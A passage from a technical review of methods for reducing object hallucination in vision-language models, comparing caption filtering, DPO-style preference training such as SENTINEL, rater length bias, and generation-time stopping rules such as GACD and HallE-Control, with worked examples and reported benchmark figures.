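Filtering reduced hallucination with hardly any change in output length, so it can do more than make a model stop earlier. But hallucination fell whether the samples removed were the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring or chosen at random. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent improved CHAIR_s by 10.2 points, and removing a random 20 percent improved it by 6.6.

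Part of this may be chance, since these are single runs too. Training on less of this data may also reduce hallucination, as in Zhai and colleagues' comparison. Either way, a filter has to beat removing the same amount of data at random, preferably over several runs, before we can credit its ranking.

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, use a similar measure but recommend nearly the opposite. Their Visual Information Gain is the average loss per token with a blurred image minus the average loss with the clear one. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", it is 0.92 with a matching photograph, 0.41 with a cat of another colour and −0.52 with a dog. They keep the samples with the highest gain and compute the loss only for tokens in them whose own gain exceeds the same threshold. They report better visual grounding with much less training signal.

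In principle, this does the same job as KnowAda's 130 answers with less computation. If a model can't detect the cup in an image, the image doesn't help it predict the word "cup", and the word is left out of the loss. The measure is taken from the model before instruction tuning, when it has only learned to connect images with text, so these captions haven't yet trained it to guess.

The method probably also affects stopping, although Lee and Hwang did not design it for that. The ordinary loss lowers the EOS score most at the start of a new sentence, where the next word is often "The" or "In". The image hardly helps predict such words (Lee and Hwang measure a gain of 0.04 for "The"), so most of them would drop out of the loss, which would remove much of the penalty for stopping. But the EOS token at the end of the caption could also drop out, and then the caption would no longer teach the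 model where to stop.

Shen and colleagues reduced hallucination by removing samples that depend strongly on the image, while Lee and Hwang keep such samples. It's hard to say why, but Shen and colleagues' other results suggest one possible explanation. When they gave more weight to tokens that the image makes more probable, models mostly named more real objects, but in several cases they also hallucinated more. Text that depends on the image may teach a model to name more of everything, which would improve scores on a test of visual understanding but worsen them on CHAIR. Shen and colleagues also measure this dependence differently from Lee and Hwang, using a model that has already learned from the captions and adding up the values instead of averaging them.

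### Filters that check whether the caption is true

A caption can be harmful because it describes something the model can't see or because it is false. False captions are a bigger problem in newer datasets, whose captions come from vision-language models that hallucinate. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) filters about 100,000 captions that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, generated for the ShareGPT4V dataset.

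A language model lists the objects in each caption, and two image models look for them in the picture. Precision is the share of listed objects that the image models find. Recall measures how closely the caption's objects match what the image models find when they search the picture for 2,792 common concepts. Wysoczańska and colleagues combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, and keep the captions that score highest.

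Their evidence is stronger than the evidence for the other filters, because they averaged three training runs for each setting and compared every filter with random selection. Whatever share of the data they kept, PaliGemma 2 did better when trained on captions chosen by this score than on a random selection of the same size. Training on the best 40 percent of the captions gave precision 3 points higher than training on the full dataset, with almost the same recall. Choosing captions by precision alone lowered recall as the selection became smaller. In 68 percent of direct comparisons, people preferred the description from a model trained on the best 20 percent to the one from a model trained on the full dataset.

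Wysoczańska and colleagues also tried a model-dependent filter, which dropped the captions that were hardest for PaliGemma 2 to predict before training. It did no better than random selection. This is a reason for caution about matching captions to a model through its probabilities alone, since a caption can be hard to predict because of unusual wording as well as invisible details. The EOS score partly avoids this problem by using only a single token.

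Checking captions for truth may also remove some details that are true but hard to see. The image models found only 72 percent of the objects in 100 of DOCCI's human-written captions, and Wysoczańska and colleagues note that these models often miss small, distant or partly hidden objects. A caption full of such objects gets a low precision score even if every word is correct. The filter might therefore work partly for the reason Yue and colleagues proposed, by removing captions with more detail than a model can perceive, although it does not use the model being trained.

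## Preference training against unsupported sentences

Preference optimisation gives a model examples of sentences it might add but shouldn't, whereas filtered or rewritten captions only show it what to write. Developers collect two answers to the same request about the same image, mark one as preferred and the other as rejected, and train the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

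The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an image and request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the whole answer $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a copy of the model frozen before this training. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

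At the start of training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer four times as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely, the loss falls to 0.30 with $\beta = 0.5$ but only to 0.59 with $\beta = 0.1$. A model trained with a small $\beta$ therefore has to move further from its original state to reach the same loss.

### What a pair does to the EOS token

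A complete answer ends with the EOS token, so a pair of complete answers also affects when the model stops. Each training step moves the EOS logit as follows, apart from a common factor that shrinks as the model learns to tell the two answers apart:

| | In the preferred answer | In the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer continues | down by $p_{\text{EOS}}$ | up by $p_{\text{EOS}}$ |
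| Where the answer ends | up by $1 - p_{\text{EOS}}$ | down by $1 - p_{\text{EOS}}$ |

The preferred answer has the same effect as a training caption under the ordinary loss, and the rejected answer has the opposite effect.

Suppose two descriptions share their first three sentences. The preferred one ends there, and the rejected one goes on to mention a cup that isn't in the picture. After the third sentence, the two descriptions together push the EOS logit up by $(1 - p_{\text{EOS}}) + p_{\text{EOS}} = 1$, however likely the model was to stop. But if a rater prefers the longer description, perhaps without noticing that the cup is absent, both pushes change sign and the model learns to continue. Whether preference training makes a model stop earlier or later depends on how the developers choose the pairs.

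### SENTINEL: choosing between two next sentences

SENTINEL, the method Peng and colleagues built on their finding about early errors, uses pairs of possible next sentences. The model starts describing a photograph and samples several candidates for the next sentence. A parser extracts the concrete objects mentioned in each candidate, and two object detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO World, check the image for them.

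An object counts as factual if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. SENTINEL ignores objects that only one detector finds. A candidate sentence with only factual objects can become the preferred sentence, and one with a hallucinated object can become the rejected one. Peng and colleagues choose preferred sentences that also mention something already in the description, because these worked slightly better. SENTINEL then adds the preferred sentence to the description and repeats the procedure until the model outputs the EOS token.

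The detectors found no hallucinations in the text before each preference pair, and the rejected sentence is the first one they flagged. The loss is DPO with this earlier text $c$ added to the input, so it compares $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, c)$ with $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, c)$.

The two sentences in a SENTINEL pair follow exactly the same text, so they differ in far fewer ways than two whole captions do and give the model a more local training signal. If only the fourth of five sentences in a rejected caption is false, DPO on whole captions also lowers the probability of the four true ones. The preferred caption probably differs from the rejected one in wording throughout, so a single pair doesn't show which difference matters.

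Peng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 such pairs from about 4,000 photographs. They tested it on AMBER and on Object HalBench, which applies the two CHAIR measures to detailed descriptions. The table also includes their tests of other methods and of variants of SENTINEL (all in percent):

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench CHAIR_s | Object HalBench CHAIR_i | AMBER CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
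| Original | 52.7 | 27.9 | 8.4 |
| Selective EOS Supervision | 40.0 | 22.2 | 6.4 |
| Detector checks each sentence during writing, no training | 33.5 | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO on whole captions | 10.1 | 5.5 | not given |
| Sentence pairs after text with hallucinations | 14.3 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| Sentence pairs after the model's usual text | 8.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SENTINEL | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

SENTINEL also reduced CHAIR_s on the 13B model, from 46.0 to 3.3 percent. The 7B model's accuracy on questions about text in images stayed at 58.2 percent with SENTINEL, whereas the changed EOS loss lowered it. SENTINEL also raised the 7B model's accuracy on illustrated science questions from 66.8 to 69.2 percent.

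With the same number of pairs, DPO on whole captions left more than twice as many descriptions that mentioned an absent object. This supports the argument for a local signal, but Peng and colleagues paired captions with as few hallucinations as possible with captions with as many as possible, and less extreme pairs might have done better.

The last three rows concern early errors. Peng and colleagues found that correcting the second sentence helped, and so did intervening only at the third. In training, pairs worked best when the preceding text was free of hallucinations. A variant trained only on pairs from the point of the first hallucination in each description still reached a CHAIR_s of 5.3 percent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from teaching the model to avoid its first error.

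### Caution without a reward for detail

SENTINEL's training reduced hallucination far more than using a detector while the model writes. Its use of two detectors explains part of the difference, but training on labels from Grounding DINO alone still gave a CHAIR_s of 14.3 percent, compared with 33.5 percent when the same detector chose among five sampled sentences at every step. Choosing among samples can't prevent a hallucination if all five sentences mention something absent from the image. The trained model may also have learned to avoid whole kinds of risky statements.

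The way SENTINEL forms pairs would encourage this. Suppose that 80 of the 100 photographs that look alike to the model contain a cup too small for it to detect. For each photograph, the model samples one sentence about a cup and one about the table, which is in every photograph. In the 20 photographs without a cup, the sentence about the table is preferred. In the other 80, both sentences are true, so they don't form a pair.

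The sentence about the cup is rejected 20 times in favor of the one about the table and is never preferred to it. Training therefore makes the cup sentence less likely, even though it is true 80 percent of the time. When the model can clearly detect a cup, the sentence is rarely false and rarely rejected. The pairs can therefore teach a model to distinguish objects it detects from objects it guesses, which the ordinary loss on captions does not do. But the pairs don't reward the model for naming one more real object, and training it not to mention cups it can't detect could also make it mention visible cups less often.

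The published results don't show how far the effect spreads. The three AMBER measures that Peng and colleagues report for descriptions all concern hallucinated objects, and they don't include Cover, the benchmark's measure of recall. A language model rated the descriptions slightly more detailed after the training (8.32 out of 10, up from 8.21), but this rating is a poor substitute for recall.

SENTINEL also has little direct effect on the EOS decision. At the first word where the two sentences differ, training on the preferred sentence pushes the EOS logit down by $p_{\text{EOS}}$ and training on the rejected one pushes it up by the same amount, so the two cancel. Later in the sentences, the EOS probability is close to zero, and sampling ends at the full stop, before the next point where the model might plausibly stop. If every candidate mentions an absent object, SENTINEL has no sentence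 to prefer and forms no pair, although stopping would be the best choice there. Adding the EOS token as a candidate would let such cases train the model directly on when to stop.

### Four ways to rank whole answers

Other methods compare complete answers, which do include the EOS token. They differ mainly in how they decide which answer is better.

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers from the same model under the same settings. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and an open vision-language model judges each claim by answering a yes/no question. The preferred answer is the one with fewer claims judged false.

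**CHAIR-DPO**, the method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, samples two answers and checks them with a detector for COCO's object classes. It marks the answer with the lower CHAIR_i as preferred and discards ties.

*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (CSR; Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) builds answers sentence by sentence. It scores each sentence by the probability the model gives it and by how well the sentence matches the image according to CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text. The answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a pair, and the procedure runs for three rounds.

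**HA-DPO.** In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) have GPT-4 compare a model's description with human annotations of the image and correct the errors. GPT-4 then rewrites both the original and the corrected description in the same style.

A model trained with DPO can learn any systematic difference between preferred and rejected answers, and the rewriting in HA-DPO guards against this. When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4's corrections without the rewriting, the model's text became less fluent as training went on, until it repeated the same word or sentence. A model can also learn differences in length this way.

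RLAIF-V's scoring rule tends to favour short answers, because a longer answer has more chances to include a false claim, so training on uncorrected pairs would raise the EOS score. Yu and colleagues therefore drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word. The pushes towards and away from stopping should then roughly balance over the dataset, although individual pairs can still differ in length.

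Yu and colleagues also found they had to correct for length when using the trained model to choose among its own answers. DPO implies a score for each answer, $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is a sum over tokens. If a typical token has become slightly less likely during training, a long answer's score falls more than a short one's, however accurate the long answer is. They therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens.

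CHAIR-DPO ranks answers by the share of object mentions that are errors rather than by the number of errors, so a longer answer is not necessarily at a disadvantage. Since CHAIR_i counts repeats, an answer that names a dog four times and an absent bench once (1/5) beats one that names a dog, a frisbee and the absent bench once each (1/3), although it says less about the picture. Two answers without errors both score zero, so the pair is dropped even if one names twice as many objects. Like SENTINEL, CHAIR-DPO therefore does not reward the more complete of two correct answers.

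Lowering $\beta$ in CHAIR-DPO lets the model move further from its original state, which removed more errors but also more real objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions on AMBER. The CHAIR score fell from 7.6 percent to 3.8 percent with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 3.0 percent with $\beta = 0.2$, while Cover fell from 51.7 percent to 48.7 and 46.6 percent, respectively.

CSR's scores should favour long answers, because the total is a sum over sentences and no sentence can score below zero. Five sentences scoring 25 each (125 in total) beat four better ones scoring 30 each (120). Yet in tests by Lee, the model trained with CSR wrote 75 words per caption, while the original wrote 90. Perhaps the competing answers had similar numbers of sentences, so the bias rarely decided which one won. The model trained with RLAIF-V wrote 93 words, so balancing the lengths seems to have worked. However, all four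 trained models named fewer real objects than the original, and for three of them, stopping the original model earlier reproduces much of the gain.

### Raters who prefer longer descriptions

These four methods base their preferences on errors or on a match with the image. Developers also train models on general judgments of which answer is better. If the raters prefer long answers, this training would make models stop later.

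Human votes show such a preference, and it is especially strong for image descriptions. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, analysed 30,000 conversations in which users saw answers from two anonymous models and voted for one. They estimated the effect of length together with the strength of each model:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma\, d)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $d$ is the normalised difference in length. The full version also includes formatting. The coefficient $\gamma$ was 0.27 over all requests and 0.46 for captioning, the highest of the eight request types. If two models are equally strong, one unit of $d$ would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50 to 57 percent overall and to 61 percent for captioning.

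Chou and colleagues suspect that most models describe the main subject correctly, so users choose by style. In line with this, users rated both answers as bad in only 11 percent of captioning votes, compared with 31 percent for homework questions. But a longer description may also contain more correct detail, so the coefficient doesn't show that users want length for its own sake.

More careful raters show a similar tendency. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, collected about 6,500 comparisons of detailed descriptions from annotators whom they had told to penalise hallucinations strictly and to ignore length. If two descriptions were of similar quality, the annotators were to mark down one that was noticeably too long. A rule that simply picks the longer description still agreed with their votes 58.5 percent of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other 68.3 percent of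 the time, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, agreed with them 62.8 percent of the time. (Ties count as a third outcome, so random guessing would score below 50 percent.)

Some of this agreement must come from quality, because better models also tend to write more. The length rule matched 67.2 percent of votes when the two models were far apart in the ranking, but only 52.1 percent when they were close. However, the reason for the preference makes little difference to how training affects the EOS token. If the preferred answers are usually longer, training on the pairs lowers the token's score at the points where those answers continue, including points where the model being trained can't detect anything more in the image.

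Replacing people with AI judges doesn't reliably remove the preference for longer answers. In tests on text, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges favoured answers that had only been expanded, while Claude slightly favoured the originals. Claude still preferred complete answers to truncated ones 96 percent of the time, so a judge can prefer complete answers without rewarding padding.

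How the judge scores answers may also matter. *Prometheus-Vision* (2024) reports no general preference for longer answers when GPT-4V scored each answer separately, and suggests this is because the judge didn't compare answers directly. RLAIF-V goes further and has its judge assess one claim at a time, so an extra sentence can't raise an answer's score but can add an error.

Neither set of human votes measures the effect of training a model on them. The closest evidence is from Chou and colleagues, who noticed that two model families, InternVL and Reka Flash, wrote unusually long answers and fell in the ranking after the correction for style. They suggest that some developers may be training models to produce long or well-formatted answers that win votes. A direct test would be to train the same model on the votes with and without balanced lengths, then compare where its descriptions end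 and how many of the added objects are actually in the image.

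## Stopping rules and detail settings at generation time

A trained model has the same tendency to stop for every user and request. Other methods act while the model is writing, and either leave its weights unchanged or add a single small layer. Some end the text automatically when the image seems to have little influence on it. Others give the user a setting to make the description more cautious or more detailed.

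### Ending the text when the image loses influence

*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents GACD, a method that includes an automatic stopping rule. GACD estimates how much the image, the request and the earlier text contribute to each token the model writes. The rule ends the description when the image's share becomes too small.

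The estimate uses gradients, which here measure how sensitive the next token's logits are to each visual token and each word in the input. GACD adds up the absolute values in the gradient to get the influence of one input token. It then totals these influences for the image ($I^v$), the prompt ($I^p$) and the model's own earlier output ($I^y$). The visual influence ratio is

$$r = \frac{I^v}{I^v + I^p + I^y}$$

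If the three totals are 10, 40 and 50, the ratio is 10 percent. Because gradients describe small changes, the ratio may not match the effect of removing the image entirely.

The published rule ends the output if $r$ is below a threshold for the token that follows "EOS". Wang and colleagues expand this as "end-of-sequence", but it almost certainly means the end of a sentence here, although they never define it that way. An end-of-sequence token would already have ended the output, so the rule could never have any effect. There must also be text after this point, because they mention measuring the hallucination rate there when they describe how they chose the thresholds.

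On that reading, the rule acts just after a full stop, where the model also makes its most important EOS decisions. The rule can end a description earlier than the model would, but it can't extend one.

Lee and Hwang found that the image hardly helps a model predict an opening word like "The", so the start of a sentence is an awkward place to measure the image's influence. Wang and colleagues themselves observe that the ratio depends on the type of token and is low for punctuation and word endings. A low ratio at "The" is therefore weak evidence of whether the objects mentioned later in the sentence are in the image, though it may still distinguish one sentence opening from another.

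The ratio also tends to fall as the text grows because $I^y$ is a sum over all earlier tokens. Suppose the image always has a total influence of 10, the prompt 20 and each earlier token 1. The ratio is then 12.5 percent after 50 tokens, 7.7 percent after 100 and just under 7 percent after 113. In this example, a rule with a 7 percent threshold would only be a length limit. Real influences vary with the image and the words, so the rule probably does more than count tokens, but part of its effect may come from counting.

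### What the rule adds to the rest of GACD

The other two parts of GACD change which words the model chooses. Visual amplification compares the logits $z$ with the logits $z^o$ that the model gives without the image, and moves further in the direction of the difference:

$$\hat{z} = (1 + \alpha)\, z - \alpha\, z^o$$

This favours tokens that the image makes more likely. GACD chooses a new $\alpha$ for each token so that the image has as much influence as the prompt or the earlier text, whichever is stronger. For example, suppose the image has an influence of 20 and the earlier text has an influence of 30, which drops to 25 without the image. The image and the earlier text have equal influence when $(1+\alpha) \cdot 20 = (1+\alpha) \cdot 30 - \alpha \cdot 25$, which gives $\alpha = 2/3$.

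The remaining part applies to nouns and targets objects that usually appear together. $z^o$ keeps the visual tokens most closely linked to objects the model has already named, so the formula weakens predictions based on those tokens. Wang and colleagues used 200 photographs that showed either a chair or a table but not both. The answer included the missing object 23.5 percent of the time, and in about a third of these cases the same visual token had the most influence on both "chair" and "table".

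Wang and colleagues added the three parts one after another, so none of their results shows the stopping rule alone. On COCO photographs they found (in percent except for length):

| Model | Version | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | original | 48.8 | 13.4 | 78.6 | 99.8 |
| | without the stopping rule | 46.2 | 11.3 | 79.4 | 95.5 |
| | full GACD | 41.0 | 10.9 | 77.3 | 85.0 |
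| InstructBLIP | original | 57.8 | 16.5 | 73.6 | 101.3 |
| | without the stopping rule | 53.2 | 14.0 | 74.6 | 105.7 |
| | full GACD | 47.4 | 13.4 | 72.3 | 93.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | original | 59.2 | 17.6 | 75.8 | 105.3 |
| | without the stopping rule | 52.3 | 14.2 | 78.0 | 95.5 |
| | full GACD | 45.0 | 12.4 | 74.9 | 83.5 |

The changes to word choice reduced hallucination and slightly raised recall in all three models. The stopping rule then lowered CHAIR_s by another 5 to 7 points, but also lowered recall by 2 to 3 points. In LLaVA-1.5 it hardly changed CHAIR_i, so the objects still mentioned were about as likely to be hallucinated as before.

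If object mentions are equally dense throughout a description, these figures imply that roughly 15 percent of the mentions removed from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions were false, compared with 11 percent of all mentions before the cut. The corresponding figures are 19 and 14 percent for InstructBLIP, and 27 and 14 percent for mPLUG-Owl2. Errors are more common towards the end of a description, so cutting at a fixed length would also remove a disproportionate share of them. Only the mPLUG-Owl2 result is weak evidence that the rule does much better than a fixed-length cut.

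It isn't clear how often the rule takes effect. The supplement to *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* reports that it ended only 8.7 percent of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and shortened the average from 85.1 to 84.4 tokens, but in the table above, adding the rule shortens the average by 10.5 tokens. If it affected only 8.7 percent of the descriptions, each would have had to lose about 120 tokens, which is more than the average description contains.

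Wang and colleagues also varied the threshold. For LLaVA-1.5, the results were:

| Threshold | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no stopping rule | 46.2 | 11.3 | 79.4 | 95.5 |
| 6% | 45.6 | 11.5 | 79.7 | 92.0 |
| 7% | 41.0 | 10.9 | 77.3 | 85.0 |
| 8% | 36.6 | 10.2 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| 9% | 31.4 | 10.2 | 70.8 | 63.9 |
| 12% | 23.5 | 6.5 | 55.0 | 54.1 |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 9 percent lowered recall by 4.4 points without improving CHAIR_i. At 12 percent, CHAIR_i was much lower, but the model named only 55 percent of the objects. Wang and colleagues call this recall competitive, although their comparison includes no published recall for the other two methods. The rise in recall at 6 percent must come from another difference between the runs, since ending a description earlier can't add objects to it.

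In LLaVA-1.6, a later version, the rule worked less well. Raising the threshold from 5 to 11 percent shortened the descriptions from 119 to 63 tokens and lowered recall from 68.5 to 53.0 percent, but CHAIR_i fell only from 8.5 to 7.5 percent. By the same estimate as before, only about 10 percent of the mentions in the removed half were false.

The best threshold ranges from 2.5 percent for mPLUG-Owl2 to 25 percent for InstructBLIP, so developers have to calibrate it for each model. The main COCO results match those in the threshold search exactly, which suggests that Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds on the photographs they used for testing. The AMBER results are therefore more convincing. On that benchmark, the full method lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score from 7.8 to 5.6 percent and left Cover at 51.0 percent. But those results are for all three parts of the method together, and on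 COCO it was the changes to word choice that protected recall.

Judging the rule itself would require comparing it with the stopping curve, which gives the same model's hallucination rate at each level of recall under a constant EOS bias. An EOS bias also takes much less computation. GACD roughly doubles the computation for a yes/no question, and it needs access to gradients, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

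### Does little influence from the image mean a guess?

The stopping rule assumes that a sentence is probably a guess if the image has little influence on it. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, measured the influence differently, by taking the image away. At each step they compared the model's probabilities with the image, $p_j$, and without it, $q_j$, using the Hellinger distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_j \left( \sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{q_j} \right)^2}$$

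The distance is 0 if the two predictions are the same and 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose the only possible tokens are "dog", "cat" and "horse", with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent with the image and 30, 40 and 30 percent without it. The distance is then 0.37. If the probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 percent with the image and 40, 35 and 25 percent without it, the distance is 0.07.

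Anand and colleagues found that the distance falls steeply as the description grows. This supports the finding by Liu, Wen and colleagues that LLaVA-1.5-7B's predictions with and without the image become more alike. Nothing in the formula grows with the number of tokens, so the decline in GACD's ratio is probably not just a result of how GACD calculates it.

But a small distance doesn't show that the model is guessing, since accurate earlier text can also make the next word easy to predict. A stopping rule based on the image's influence could then cut off a true sentence.

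The assumption also fails when the image strongly influences a wrong word. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model InternVL2 lists a knife that is not on the table, although the image influences that word more than the text does. Something in the picture evidently suggested a knife. A rule that checks only for weak visual influence would miss such an error.

Anand and colleagues respond to the decline by reducing the pull of the text rather than by stopping. CRoPS contrasts the normal prediction with two deliberately weakened ones and favours tokens that those make less likely. One weakened prediction uses only the visual tokens that receive the least attention. The other uses no image at all and only the least-attended text tokens. Its weight grows with the step $t$ as $e^{0.02t} - 1$, which is 0.2 at step 10, 1.7 at step 50 and 6.4 at step 100. (The paper's pseudocode gives the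 growing weight to the other prediction, which contradicts the main text.)

Removing some of the text matters because, late in the description, removing only the image barely changes the prediction and so leaves little to contrast. When Anand and colleagues used just one weakened prediction, removing only the image gave a CHAIR_s of 45.4 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Removing the most-attended text as well lowered this to 43.2 percent, but removing the same amount of text at random raised it to 50.7 percent.

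The full CRoPS method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_s on COCO from 57.0 to 39.5 percent and its CHAIR_i from 17.0 to 10.2 percent. Recall rose slightly, from 75.0 to 76.3 percent. For Qwen2-VL, a newer model, CHAIR_s fell from 33.2 to 26.9 percent and recall barely changed. These figures are averages over three runs. However, the comparison is with random sampling, which tends to produce more errors than greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_s is about 50 percent in other experiments, so part of the gain may come from undoing the effects of sampling. CRoPS also took three times as long as plain sampling.

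Even so, these results weaken the case for stopping when the image loses influence. If a different way of choosing words makes descriptions more accurate without lowering recall, the model could still add correct details at the points where its predictions had come to depend mostly on the text.

### Length, coverage and willingness to guess

Wang and colleagues suggest that users could adjust GACD's threshold to suit their application. This would mainly change the length of the text. Users might also want to control coverage, which recall measures, and how strong the visual evidence for an object must be before the model mentions it.

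A caption's length and the number of objects it names can vary separately. "A dog, a frisbee, a person and a car" names four objects in nine words, while "A shaggy brown dog leaps high to catch a bright red frisbee" names two in twelve. Either caption could come from a cautious model or from one that guesses, since neither length nor object count shows whether the model could see the objects it named.

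In Anand and colleagues' comparison, ClearSight, which strengthens the visual signal inside the model, lowered Qwen2-VL's CHAIR_s from 33.2 to 13.5 percent, far below the result for CRoPS. But recall dropped from 68.1 to 38.2 percent, and CHAIR_i rose from 8.0 to 8.7 percent. Fewer descriptions contained an error because they named fewer objects, but each object they named was slightly more likely to be absent from the image.

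Some training methods also have a setting that trades detail against accuracy, such as KnowAda's threshold for unknown details. The developer fixes this setting before training, so a user who wants a different balance needs a different model.

### An adjustable layer for guesses

Zhai and colleagues traced hallucinations to training captions that mention barely visible objects. They then built HallE-Control, which lets the user choose how much guessing to allow in each description. Its setting, $\varepsilon$, runs from −1 (describe only what is visible) to +1 (include likely guesses). Zhai and colleagues argue that guesses can be useful. For instance, a robot whose camera shows only a cat's paw under a door should infer that a cat is behind the door and avoid pushing it open.

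To train the setting, they first sorted the labelled objects in each COCO photograph with RAM, a network that recognises many kinds of objects. Those that RAM detected counted as visible, and those it missed counted as objects that a vision-language model would have to guess. They then prepared two sets of captions:

- For $\varepsilon = -1$, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new captions that use only the objects RAM had detected.
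- For $\varepsilon = +1$, they took LLaVA's 23,000 original detailed captions, which also mention the missed objects, and put those objects in square brackets.

RAM only approximates what the vision-language model itself can perceive. KnowAda tests this more directly by questioning the model, but that takes much more computation.

Zhai and colleagues froze the whole model and trained a single linear layer $W$ on the two sets. If $B(x)$ is the vector that the decoder computes for the next token and $H$ is the final step that turns this vector into logits, the adjusted model is

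$$M'(x) = H\big(B(x) + \varepsilon\, W(B(x))\big)$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original model. Since $H$ is also linear in LLaVA, the logits equal $H(B(x)) + \varepsilon\, H(W(B(x)))$. The layer calculates an adjustment for every token from the current context, and the user's setting $\varepsilon$ multiplies it. An EOS bias is the special case in which the adjustment is constant and applies only to the EOS token.

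The setting can therefore also change when a description ends. Suppose that after a sentence, "The" has a logit of 2.0 and the EOS token 1.5, and that the layer's adjustments are −0.4 for "The" and +0.3 for EOS. With $\varepsilon = +1$, the logits become 1.6 and 1.8, and the description ends. With $\varepsilon = -1$, they become 2.4 and 1.2, and it continues. The more cautious setting does not necessarily produce the shorter description.

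Zhai and colleagues found exactly this when they tested the layer on 100 photographs, with GPT-4 checking the captions:

| Model | Setting | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Coverage | Objects | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | original | 64 | 16.0 | 33.4 | 8.9 | 109 |
| | +1 | 65 | 14.6 | 36.1 | 8.4 | 102 |
| | +0.5 | 65 | 14.4 | 32.3 | 8.5 | 104 |
| | −0.5 | 66 | 13.8 | 33.1 | 8.4 | 106 |
| | −1 | 43 | 6.4 | 34.4 | 8.8 | 136 |
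| 7B | original | 82 | 25.3 | 33.6 | 9.3 | 110 |
| | +1 | 89 | 26.6 | 32.8 | 9.7 | 109 |
| | +0.5 | 85 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.8 | 109 |
| | −0.5 | 81 | 24.9 | 35.9 | 8.0 | 118 |
| | −1 | 76 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 8.0 | 134 |

In the 13B model, moving the setting from +1 to −1 lowered CHAIR_i from 14.6 to 6.4 percent, while the descriptions became a third longer. They named about as many objects, so most of the added words must describe the same objects or the scene in more detail. In one example, the output includes a remark that a telephone on a desk suggests a workstation with several functions. A longer description therefore doesn't always carry a higher risk of hallucinated objects, because additional sentences don't always introduce new objects.

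The extra length may be a side effect of the training data. The two sets of captions differ in more than the objects they mention, because GPT-4 wrote them at different times from different object lists. If the captions for −1 happened to be longer, the layer would have learned to produce longer descriptions at that setting.

The setting also has a very uneven effect. In the 13B model, CHAIR_i stays close to 14 percent from +1 to −0.5 and then drops by more than half. Zhai and colleagues had expected a gradual change, because earlier work on a similar layer showed that an intermediate setting gives approximately a mixture of the two extreme probability distributions. But even if the probabilities change gradually, greedy decoding picks a different token only when that token becomes the most probable. In the invented example above, the EOS token overtakes "The" at $\varepsilon = 0.71$, so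 every setting below that produces the same token at that point.

The 7B model changed more gradually but much less. At −1 its CHAIR_i was only 4.4 points below the original model's. It received images at a lower resolution (224 pixels wide instead of 336), so it probably captured less detail and may have had less reliable visual information to use at a cautious setting.

A difference in scoring may also have contributed. The 13B version learned to write the brackets, and Zhai and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to ignore any object inside them. Some of the model's guesses may therefore not have counted as errors, which would make the comparison with the original model too favourable. This scoring difference probably doesn't explain the gap between −1 and +1, because the published examples contain far more brackets at +1. At that setting, the model lists more than 40 bracketed items for one kitchen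 photograph, repeating many of them "on the counter" and "in the background". The 7B version learned from captions without brackets, so its smaller improvement is the safer estimate of the layer's effect.

### Marking guesses instead of leaving them out

Zhai and colleagues also trained LLaVA directly on the bracketed captions, without the adjustable layer. The resulting model puts brackets around objects that seem to be guesses. In the 7B version, 63.9 percent of the bracketed objects were hallucinations, compared with 17.1 percent of the others.

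The paper's best-known claim, a 44 percent reduction in hallucination, comes from this model and depends on a change to how CHAIR_i is calculated. Bracketed objects that are absent from the image do not count as hallucinations, but all bracketed objects still count towards the total number of objects. With this change, CHAIR_i falls from 25.3 percent in the original model to 14.0 percent.

The published averages make it possible to undo the change:

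| 7B model | Objects per caption | Share absent | Absent objects per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
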